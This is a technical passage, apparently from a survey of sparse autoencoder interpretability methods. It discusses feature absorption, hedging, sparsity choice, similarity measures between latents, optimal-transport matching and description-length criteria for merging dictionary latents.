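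To measure how common absorption is, the team looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent for the letter was inactive. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the second largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 0.35. They rose with width and sparsity. Absorption appeared in every dictionary the team tested, including some for two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

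The rates are probably too low, because the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. But Shi and colleagues note that the thresholds were set by hand, the false positive rate is unknown, and the tests on language models cover only spelling. The measure also fails from about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onward, where the network has already moved the letter information away from the word.

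The two-feature example suggests a check that takes less compute than an ablation. Under absorption, the parent's encoder direction has a negative component along the child feature's direction, but its decoder direction does not. This mismatch could have other causes, so an ablation is still needed to confirm absorption.

Absorption calls for two levels of grouping, with the latents combined for detection but kept separate for steering. A detector for words starting with S should include the "short" latent, but merging that latent with the general S latent for steering would push the network toward the word "short" as well as toward the letter. If the general latent has lost many cases to specific ones, it is better to retrain, perhaps with an architecture designed to reduce absorption. A narrower dictionary also reduces absorption but creates a different fault.

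### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

That fault is feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced to the reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, and its direction, used for both encoding and decoding, lies at an angle $\theta$ from $v_1$ toward $v_2$. With the same inputs as before, the average squared length that it reconstructs is

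$$p_{10}\cos^2\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent represents the parent alone. The slope there is $2p_{11}$, so tilting the latent toward the child reduces the error if the two features ever occur together. The best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$.

In one of the team's experiments, the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. For these values, the formula gives a latent with 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, and the trained latent had about a quarter as much.

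A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because the child never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. It did help when the features had a weak positive correlation but no hierarchy. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. With enough latents for both features, the SAE separated correlated pairs correctly. For a parent and child, a wider dictionary would instead replace this mixing with absorption.

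To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the extended and the original version on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction included part of a feature that now has its own latent, the extra training should remove that part. The hedging degree is the average shift of the old decoder directions along the new ones, minus the shift along random directions. Absorption should not affect the result, because it changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

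On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero, even at 65,536. In one case, the team added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

The remedy for hedging is to train a wider dictionary. Regrouping latents cannot undo it, because the unwanted piece is inside a single latent. However, Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a latent that mixes them describes the network correctly. Telling this apart from hedging requires evidence about the network as well as the dictionary.

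### A badly chosen sparsity level

Latents can mix features even in a wide enough dictionary if L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made artificial data from 50 features, with an average of 11 present in each input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

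Setting L0 too low does damage because the correct dictionary then reconstructs worse than one that mixes features. With only 5 active latents for 11 features, the correct directions gave an average squared error of 4.88, while the mixed ones gave 2.73. In a smaller test with five features, two present on average, the researchers started training from the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved the SAE away from it. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up a piece of it.

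Merging latents by decoder angle can combine unrelated latents that have both picked up part of the same third feature. Suppose two latents represent perpendicular features, but each decoder vector also includes $c$ times a third feature perpendicular to both. The cosine between the decoder vectors is then $c^2/(1+c^2)$ instead of 0, or 0.2 if $c$ is one half.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn this side effect into a diagnostic. They compute the average size of the cosine over all pairs of decoder directions,

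$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs } i < j,$$

for SAEs trained at several values of L0, and look for the lowest value. On the artificial data, the minimum fell at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 that their method selected matched the one where probes on a few latents worked best. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

One L0 may not suit every feature, though. In the first-letter experiment, the best L0 was around 30 to 50 for some letters but the lowest value tested for rare letters such as Z.

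When L0 is too low, restarting training is the safest option. In the 50-feature test, an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 still learned the correct features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect ones. The problem would not have shown up in reconstruction scores, because at a low L0 the incorrect dictionary scores better.

### Latents for combinations of features

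A dictionary may also contain a latent for a combination, such as "red triangle", when the network represents only "red" and "triangle". Chanin and colleagues credit this observation to Demian Till. As in the visual cortex example, one latent pointing at the sum of two features needs less activation than two separate latents. Covering the three colors and three shapes described earlier this way takes nine latents instead of six, so wider dictionaries have more room for combinations.

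A combination latent resembles an absorbing one because both include the direction of a broader feature that has its own latent. But the "short" latent also has a direction of its own besides "starts with S", whereas a "red triangle" latent that exists only to save activation has nothing beyond its two parts. This suggests adapting the test used on "short" by removing the red and triangle directions from the latent and checking whether ablating what remains has any effect.

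If the latent has no extra direction, it should usually be split into its parts. The exception is when later layers respond to red triangles differently from how they respond to red things or triangles separately. A later layer can do this without an extra direction, by reacting only when both parts are present, so the test could miss it.

### What an optimal dictionary must look like

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, William Dorrell derives splitting and absorption from a single condition. He studies dictionaries with decoder directions of length one and a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). He leaves out the encoder, so the activations can take whatever non-negative values work best.

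We can derive the condition for two latents, P and C, by checking whether a small change could lower the penalty without affecting the reconstruction. Their activations are $z_P$ and $z_C$, and the angle between their decoder directions is $\theta$.

1. Lower P's activation by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of C's, and add $\varepsilon$ times P's direction to C's direction. The reconstruction stays the same.
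2. The penalty on P falls by $\varepsilon\,\overline{z_C}$, where the bar is an average over all inputs. Rescaling C's direction to length one raises the penalty on C by $\varepsilon\cos\theta\,\overline{z_C}$. The net saving is $\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)\,\overline{z_C}$.
3. Wherever C fires without P, P's activation would now be negative, which the rules forbid. To prevent this, raise P's activation on every input by $\varepsilon$ times C's largest activation on those inputs, and adjust the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ to compensate.

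An optimal dictionary must leave no such saving available, so the cost in step 3 must be at least as large as the saving in step 2:

$$(1-\cos\theta)\,\overline{z_C} \;\le\; \max_{\text{inputs with } z_P = 0} z_C$$

Dorrell's full condition covers all the other latents at once. Their cosines with P, with the signs reversed, must together form a point in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of their rescaled activations while P is off.

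Suppose C is a child of P and fires only when P does. The right-hand side is then zero, while the left-hand side is positive unless the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires only alongside it, even if the network clearly represents both features.

Splitting removes the problem by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. Each of these fires while the others are off, so the right-hand side is no longer zero. Absorption also removes it, by narrowing the "dog" latent to dogs without a breed latent, so that it no longer fires alongside the breed latents. A related condition on the reconstruction error explains hedging in hierarchies. If "labrador" has no latent, an optimal dictionary must mix the "labrador" direction into the "dog" latent, however different the two directions are.

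Splitting need not stop at breeds. Suppose two latents with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ rebuild an input together, at a penalty of $a_1 + a_2$. A single latent pointing straight at the same place would need an activation of only

$$\lVert a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 \rVert \le a_1 + a_2,$$

which is strictly smaller unless $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the same. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore uses at most one latent per input. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray, meaning a straight line running outward from $b_{\text{dec}}$, and inputs very close to $b_{\text{dec}}$ need none.

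The number of rays depends on the data. On points in a cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four of them. Language model activations vary in so many ways that splitting could continue almost indefinitely, and a continuous feature, such as a position on a circle, has many rays by itself. This helps explain the earlier case in which 1,000 latents did better than two on data with two features. Those data were two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The result assumes unlimited data, so overfitting cannot explain it.

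The same theory predicts one kind of duplicate that clearly should be merged. If a quantity varies along a single line and is at its minimum on fewer than half of the inputs, the best dictionary gives it two latents pointing in opposite directions, because activations cannot be negative. Sun and colleagues, whose work Dorrell cites, found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2. Each pair can be treated as one latent that takes positive and negative values.

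Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens in a sample of OpenWebText. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, and neither did any of the 77 million pairs at a cutoff of 0.2%.

Violations appeared on less familiar data. French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced them, but English Wikipedia did not. Dorrell also applied the SAE to other layers and found 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none at layers 7 and 9. In one case, a latent for foreign words in English text fired so widely on French text that a latent for "as" and "like" never fired without it. On the original web pages, the grammar latents in such pairs almost always fired without the other latent.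 These hierarchies came from using the SAE on the wrong data, so anyone diagnosing a hierarchy should use text like the training text.

Passing the test is fairly weak evidence, because the right-hand side is a maximum. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, its activation is 100 times its average whenever it fires. Since $1-\cos\theta$ is at most 2, a single token with C active and P silent is then enough to pass. The result rules out strict nesting among these latents but not near-hierarchies. Dorrell also says that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, that they apply to basic dictionary learning and not to particular encoders, and that he tested only pairs and some larger sets.

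Even so, splitting alone is not evidence about how the network divides its concepts. A network that represents "dog" and "labrador" as a hierarchy would lead to split or absorbed latents, but data with no finer structure can also lead to splitting. In the earlier case of a yes-or-no property spread over many latents in GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the latents play different roles in the network.

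### Matching the response to the cause

Checking sparsity and width first makes sense because retraining changes every latent and would undo any earlier grouping. Several causes can act on the same latent.

| Cause | Signature | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L0 too low | Pieces of correlated features in every latent; average decoder cosine falls as L0 rises | Retrain from the start with a higher L0 |
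| L0 too high | Some mixed latents among many good ones; average decoder cosine falls as L0 drops | Retrain with a lower L0 |
| Hedging | Old decoder directions shift when extra latents join the dictionary | Retrain with a wider dictionary, then check for absorption |
| Hierarchy with a clean split | A probe improves sharply with a second latent; together the latents cover the parent | Merge for questions about the parent; keep separate for questions about the children |
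| Absorption | General latent silent or weak on some cases; ablating a specific latent there removes the general information | Keep two levels; include the absorbing latents when detecting the parent; retrain if there are many |
| Combination of features | Direction close to the sum of two others, with no effect left after removing both | Split into the parts, unless the network treats the combination specially |
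| One signed quantity | Two latents with opposite directions that do not fire together | Merge into one latent with positive and negative values |
| Splitting from the objective alone | More latents at each greater width, with no difference in their effects on the network | Merge |

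## Measuring how alike two latents are

Several of these responses depend on whether latents are alike, which can mean that they have matching directions, fire on the same inputs, or affect the network in the same way. Two latents can be alike in one of these ways and differ in another, so calling them "the same" means little without a stated measure.

### Three measures of similarity

Take two latents $i$ and $j$ from the same place in the network, either from one SAE or from two. Their decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between their directions:

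$$s_{\text{dec}} = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

This measure compares what two latents add to the reconstruction when they fire. It uses only the SAE's weights, so it needs no text and very little computation.

Activation similarity, written $s_{\text{act}}$, compares when the latents fire. It is the co-activation defined earlier in the comparison with brain scans, and its value depends on the text used to compute the averages.

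Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when someone removes each latent. Let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns the activations $x$ into scores for the possible next tokens. Removing latent $i$ changes the scores by

$$e_i(x) = F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - F(x),$$

and the causal similarity of the two latents is

$$s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\overline{e_i \cdot e_j}}{\sqrt{\overline{\lVert e_i \rVert^2}\;\overline{\lVert e_j \rVert^2}}}.$$

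This costs the most, because every latent needs its own extra run through the rest of the network.

None of the three compares encoder weights directly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defends using decoder directions on the grounds that the encoder sets when a latent fires and the decoder sets what it contributes. It adds that training already discourages duplicate encoders. Two latents with the same encoder weights would always fire together at the same strength, so one latent pointing along the sum of their directions could replace both at a lower sparsity penalty. The usual objective does not similarly discourage duplicate decoder directions.

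### Same direction, different inputs

Decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even in a dictionary that reconstructs everything perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples.

Suppose the activations always lie along one direction, with varying strength. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2, and another fires when it is above 2. Both point the same way, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose the activations always contain two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, with one latent for each. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

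Merging would make sense in the first example, since the two latents only divide up the range of one quantity. In the second, we cannot tell from the data whether the network has one feature or two. A sparsity penalty would favor a single latent pointing between the two directions, so a trained SAE would probably not keep this perfectly matched pair.

Real dictionaries contain milder versions of this disagreement. Zhang and Wang took pairs of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 and matched them with pairs from the same SAE that fired about as often but had a cosine below 0.3. They then checked how far the tokens that activated each latent overlapped:

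| Overlap of the activating tokens | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| One latent's tokens mostly inside the other's | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Nearly the same tokens | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partial | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Two latents with a high decoder cosine are therefore much more likely to be near-duplicates, but most such pairs are not. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fired on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder cosine was 0.76, but the two latents never fired on the same token in a fresh sample of text. Merging them would hide the difference between singular and plural, which a network needs to predict whether "is" or "are" comes next.

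High cosines can also come from the wrong sparsity level, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed.

### When co-activation limits causal similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues also work out how causal similarity relates to the other two measures. Suppose that removing a latent is a small enough change for the output to respond in a straight line. The effect of removing latent $i$ is then about $-f_i(x)\,J d_i$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) holds the rate at which each output score changes with each activation. If $J$ is the same for every input, causal similarity splits into two factors:

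$$s_{\text{caus}} \approx s_{\text{act}} \cdot \cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so under these conditions causal similarity can't exceed co-activation.

In a real network, $J$ changes from input to input. A similar bound holds for the linear estimate, but it uses a weighted co-activation that gives more weight to tokens where the output is sensitive to both latents. If the response is nonlinear, the exact causal similarity may exceed the bound by an amount that depends on how sharply the response curves along the whole path from "latent present" to "latent removed". Checking the curvature only at the starting point is not enough. For example, $F(z) = z + 9z^3$ has slope 1 and zero curvature at $z = 0$, but moving from 0 to $-1$ changes the output by $-10$, while the linear estimate is $-1$.

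Decoder similarity is a poor guide to effects because of the second factor. Later layers may ignore some directions and respond strongly to others. Two perpendicular directions can have identical effects if $J$ maps them to the same vector, while two with a cosine of 0.98 can have exactly opposite effects if the network ignores the part they share and responds only to the small part in which they differ.

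Causal similarity can't show that two latents have the same effect if they never fire on the same token. At least one of $e_i$ and $e_j$ is then zero on every token, so their causal similarity is exactly 0. The letter and digit latents for base64 would score 0 even if each raised the same next tokens by the same amount whenever it fired. Testing whether the children of a split have the same effect requires a different comparison, such as adding each latent's direction to the same inputs.

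In practice, decoder and activation similarity are cheap enough to compute first, and together they narrow down the possibilities:

| Decoder similarity | Activation similarity | Likely explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near-duplicates | Merge if ablating each has a similar effect |
| High | Low | Children of a split; absorption; different uses of a shared direction | Compare effects before merging |
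| Low | High | Different features that occur together; parts of one larger feature | Keep both directions, and group them only if the network uses them together |
| Low or negative | Low | Unrelated latents; distant points on a multidimensional feature | Keep apart unless there is other evidence |

### Similar explanations are weaker evidence

Researchers often have a language model write a short explanation of each latent from the text that activates it most. Comparing these explanations gives a fourth kind of similarity, which broadly agrees with decoder similarity. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs should learn consistent features across training runs, reports that GPT-4.1 found little in common between the explanations of matched latents when the latents' directions were far apart, and much more when they were close.

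Zhang and Wang measured the strength of this relationship on 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs. They turned each explanation into a vector, then compared the cosine between each pair's explanation vectors with the pair's decoder cosine. The rank correlation was moderate at 0.42, where 1 would mean that the two measures put all pairs in the same order. It was also consistent across SAEs, with a positive value in 130 of the 136.

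Explanations are too coarse to decide whether latents should be merged. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five latents in a single SAE whose explanations all concern coffee. If they came from a split, one would expect them to behave similarly on coffee-related words. But the latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" had very low activations on all the words tested. Explanations can also make related latents look unrelated, as they probably would for the "short" latent that had absorbed "starts with S".

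Two matching explanations are therefore a good reason to look at a pair more closely, and no more than that.

### Why a threshold misses splits

A common way to find a latent's counterpart in another dictionary is to accept any latent whose similarity to it is above a threshold, often 0.7, but this works badly for splits.

Call the average of a latent's squared activation its energy. In the clean split described earlier, if child $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of the parent's energy, its activation similarity to the parent is $\sqrt{p_i}$. For three children with unequal shares:

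| Child | Share of the parent's energy | Similarity to the parent | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.71 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.55 | No |
| C | 0.2 | 0.45 | No |

Only child A passes the threshold, which leaves half of the parent's energy unmatched. A reader would conclude that the parent has survived as A and that B and C are new.

The problem gets worse with more children. To reach a similarity of 0.7, a child needs at least 49% of the energy, so at most two children can pass. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites a "San Francisco" latent that split into two latents in a dictionary four times as wide and eleven in one 34 times as wide. If eleven children shared the energy equally, each would have a similarity of 0.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would also admit pairs that overlap by chance, and the number of such pairs depends on the null distribution.

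In this idealized model, decoder similarity would find all three children because they keep the parent's direction. Real children usually also have directions of their own, and these can point far from the parent's, as the "short" latent's did.

Adding up the children's activations before comparing them with the parent would fix the problem. In the example, the sum of A, B and C reproduces the parent exactly, so its similarity to the parent is 1. But this requires knowing which latents to add, and a wide dictionary has too many combinations to try them all.

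### Matching by optimal transport

Optimal transport avoids the search by letting a latent have several partial counterparts. In general, it finds the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. Suvorikova and colleagues use it to compare two whole dictionaries in four steps:

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy, with all decoder directions scaled to length one. Write $a_j$ for the weights in the first dictionary and $b_k$ for those in the second. Each set adds up to 1.
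2. Set the cost of moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ at $c_{jk} = 2(1 - s_{\text{act}})$. The cost is 0 if their activations are always proportional and 2 if they never fire together.
3. Find the plan, a table of amounts $P_{jk} \ge 0$ in which each row adds up to $a_j$ and each column to $b_k$, that minimizes

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon \sum_{j,k} P_{jk} \log \frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k}.$$

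4. Divide each amount by the weight of the latent it came from. The transported fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$.

The term with $\varepsilon$ makes the best plan unique and quick to compute, but it also spreads the plan's weight over more latents. The total cost, $\sum c_{jk}P_{jk}$, measures how different the two dictionaries are. It is a sum over pairs of latents, so one can also see which latents contribute most.

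In the split above, the transported fractions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and no child goes missing. If the problem contains only this family of latents, the result is automatic, because the parent's weight has nowhere else to go. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, and the fractions become informative. The total cost is harder to interpret. This perfectly clean split costs

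$$0.5 \cdot 2(1-0.71) + 0.3 \cdot 2(1-0.55) + 0.2 \cdot 2(1-0.45) \approx 0.79$$

on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the children have lost nothing. A high cost therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has missed a feature.

Absorption leaves a different pattern from splitting, because an absorbing latent draws on two sources, while each child in a split draws on a single parent. Suppose one dictionary has a general latent and a specific one, and in the other dictionary the specific latent has absorbed 20% of the general latent's energy. The general latent's similarity to its reduced counterpart is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, and the two specific latents have a similarity of 1. Both pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7, so the absorption would go undetected. The transport plan shows it, because 20% of the general latent goes to the absorbing latent, which also receives all of the specific one.

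The 20% is exact only under strong assumptions: the two features have proportional strengths wherever they occur together, no other latents take part, $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, and the cost is computed from activations. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the general and the specific feature push the output in opposite directions, and a plan based on causal similarity gives a fraction that no longer equals the absorbed share.

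### Experiments on four language models

The team tested the method on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, and two models trained on simple children's stories (TinyStories-1M and TinyStories-33M). In each comparison, the SAEs had the same width and training data and differed only in their random starting values (seeds). The experiments therefore show how the method behaves on real dictionaries, but they don't test whether it correctly identifies latents that split between a narrow dictionary and a wide one.

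In one example from TinyStories-1M, two latents in different SAEs both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's weight. Both percentages describe the same amount of weight, so their ratio only reflects that the receiving latent has nearly twice as much energy. Determining whether one latent is a narrower part of the other would require comparing the tokens that activate them.

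The main experiment tested whether the SAEs disagree more on one topic than on another. For five SAEs of width 64 on TinyStories-1M, with $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the average cost was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.023 to 0.030, accounting only for the choice of stories. In a second run, an interval accounting for the choice of seeds was almost three times as wide, from 0.016 to 0.037. A comparison based on one SAE of each kind could miss this larger uncertainty from the choice of seeds.

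The result did not hold for the larger models. The table gives the difference between the topics at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, with intervals that allow for variation between seeds. As a check on blurring, the last column gives the share of weight that stays with the same latent when an SAE is compared with itself. Without blurring, this share would be 100%.

| Model | Width | SAEs | Difference between topics | 95% interval | Weight kept in self-comparison |
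|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 64 | 20 | 0.0207 | 0.0177 to 0.0236 | nearly 100% |
| TinyStories-33M | 3,072 | 10 | 0.0004 | −0.0023 to 0.0032 | 76% |
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 10 | 0.0011 | −0.0014 to 0.0035 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 10 | −0.0016 | −0.0049 to 0.0016 | 29% |

The last column matters when using the fractions to decide on merges. In Pythia-160M, the plan spread 71% of the weight over other latents even though each latent could be matched perfectly to itself. If such a plan divides a latent among many others, the latent may not have split at all. Comparing an SAE with itself at the same $\varepsilon$ takes little compute and can reveal this problem.

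The fractions also depend on the text. In each of the seven combinations of model and width, between 55 and 91 of the 120 tested fractions differed significantly between the two topics, even in the models where the average cost did not. A grouping based on one kind of text therefore needs checking on another.

Weighting by energy gives a few very active latents a lot of influence. In GPT-2 small, 6 to 11 latents accounted for half the energy, and in the larger models such latents often fired on punctuation and function words. Most of the disagreement between SAEs came from other latents. In the three larger models, the lowest-energy latents, which together held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the measured disagreement.

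Confidence intervals can also be unreliable for rare latents. In a simulation, one document in 200 belonged to a type that strongly affected the results. With samples of 64 documents, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 27.5% of the time, because most samples included no document of that type. With 4,096 documents, they contained it 93.5% of the time. An interval for a latent that fires on a rare topic is therefore trustworthy only if the sample includes plenty of text on that topic.

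### One-to-one matching

The Hungarian algorithm pairs the latents of two dictionaries so that the total similarity is as high as possible and no latent is used twice. For dictionaries of equal width, this is the same as optimal transport with equal weights and no entropic regularization. It is useful for testing whether two training runs found the same latents, and researchers often use it to compute persistence rates. But it cannot represent a split, because it pairs the parent with at most one child.

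Nearest-neighbor matching lets several latents choose the same counterpart, so the direction of the search matters. In the example with three children, a search from the narrow dictionary to the wide one finds only child A. A search from the wide dictionary to the narrow one finds the parent three times, because each child has some similarity to the parent and none to unrelated latents that never fire with it. Comparing the two searches is a simple first test for splits that needs no transport plan. But it doesn't measure how much of the parent each child has taken over, and each search always returns a neighbor, even for a latent with no real counterpart.

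The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the matching rule. In the five SAEs for TinyStories-1M, about 30% of latents had a nearest neighbor with activation similarity above 0.7, but only about 1% had one with decoder similarity above 0.7.

### Comparing the contexts in which latents fire

Co-activation counts two latents as alike only if they fire on the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, relax this by comparing the contexts in which the latents fire. For each latent, they take the tokens that activate it most strongly and record the network's activation vectors at those tokens, weighted by the strength of the latent. The distance between two latents is the lowest cost of turning one weighted set of vectors into the other:

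$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the activation vectors for the two latents' contexts, $c$ is the cost of moving between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved. This method compares two latents by moving weight between their contexts, then picks the nearest neighbor. Suvorikova and colleagues instead compare two dictionaries by moving weight between latents.

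This should help with latents produced by a split. The letter and digit latents for base64 never fire on the same token, but the network's activations on letters and digits within a base64 string are probably similar, so the distance between the latents would be small. The distance between the latents for "they" and "he" would probably be small too, so a small distance does not show that a merge is harmless.

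Cao and colleagues mainly matched latents between layers, where decoder directions are hard to compare. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found 38,125 cases in Pythia-160M in which removing one latent strongly changed another in the layer's output. In 88.0% of these cases, the affected latent had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both of the latents that predicted it. In a more limited test on Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 53.6%. These results concern whether one latent influences another, not whether two latents are the same, but they give another reason not to treat a low cosine as a lack of connection.

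To score the matches, Cao and colleagues had a language model caption both latents and judge whether the captions were similar. For neighboring layers of Gemma-2-2B, it judged 58.6% of the matches from their method similar, compared with 20.4% of those from decoder cosine. For neighboring layers of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they replaced latents with their matches, the two methods preserved the activations and the model's predictions almost equally well. Their method's advantage on Gemma is therefore mostly in caption similarity, the weakest of the four kinds of similarity.

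They also used the distance to group latents, which is closer to merging them. They divided sets of 50 latents into five groups, had a language model caption half of each group, and asked it to pick out the other half from a mixture. On Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 60% of the time with these groups and 52% with groups based on decoder cosine similarity. On GPT-2, it was right 69% of the time with either method.

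Their analysis also gives a rule for when to trust a match. If sampling error changes each distance by at most $\epsilon$, the nearest neighbor stays the same when the second-nearest is more than $2\epsilon$ further away. They recommend a similar margin for groups and suggest leaving a latent ungrouped, or marking it as uncertain, when it is near the boundary between two groups.

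## Deciding by description length

Similarity measures show which latents resemble each other, but not how similar latents must be before they should be merged. The minimum description length (MDL) principle gives a more definite answer. Under this principle, each dictionary is a way of compressing the network's activations, and the best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits.

### The principle and its first use on dictionaries

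An efficient code gives short codewords to common events and long ones to rare events. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, every probability distribution defines a code in which an event of probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. An event with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, for example. If a latent is simply on or off, and on with probability $p$, its average cost per token is the entropy

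$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is one half and is small for a latent that rarely fires.

The receiver of a compressed message also needs the model behind the code, and sending the model takes bits too. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the MDL principle to Rissanen's work from 1978 and gives its two-part form:

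$$L(\text{total}) = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

A more complex model usually shortens the second part and lengthens the first.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used this to choose the size of dictionaries for small patches of images. They extended the method in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). Their code has three parts: the dictionary, the sparse weights and the reconstruction error. A component stays in the dictionary only if it shortens the total. They tried three ways of searching for the shortest code for one photograph, which takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed:

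| Search | Components | Bits per pixel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start large and remove components | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Start empty, add components, retrain fully each time | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Start empty, add components, retrain briefly each time | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many components as the smallest, but its code is less than 2% shorter. The number of components therefore depended mostly on the search method, which suggests that MDL may not reveal a network's true number of features.

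Brain mappers already use a related method. Arslan and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion to score parcellations against task activity. Ramírez and Sapiro note that, with enough data, this criterion is equivalent to an early form of minimum description length (MDL).

### A sparse autoencoder as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to SAEs. They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the latent activations for every token, and transmits the decoder once so that the friend can rebuild the network's activations. With enough tokens, the decoder becomes a negligible part of the message, so they leave it out of the description length. They compare only SAEs whose reconstruction error stays below a chosen tolerance, because otherwise the shortest message would be an empty one.

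A complicated decoder might compress better still, but nobody could understand its latents one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a set of activations and $z_i$ is the part from latent $i$, then

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

This requirement lets a researcher interpret or steer one latent without checking the others. Checking every pair would be impractical, since a dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 312 million pairs. The requirement also means that each latent has its own description length in the code, and the total is the sum of these lengths.

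There is a simple upper bound on the cost for a sender who ignores how often each latent fires:

$$\text{bits per token} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of an active latent, and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to say which of the $D$ latents it is. Widening the dictionary usually allows a lower L0 at the same error, but makes each active latent more expensive to name. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes for GPT-2 small, with $B = 7$:

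| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Latents of a published SAE ($L_0 = 65$, $D = 25{,}000$) | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The 768 raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible input of 128 tokens | 7 × 1,999 | 13,993 |

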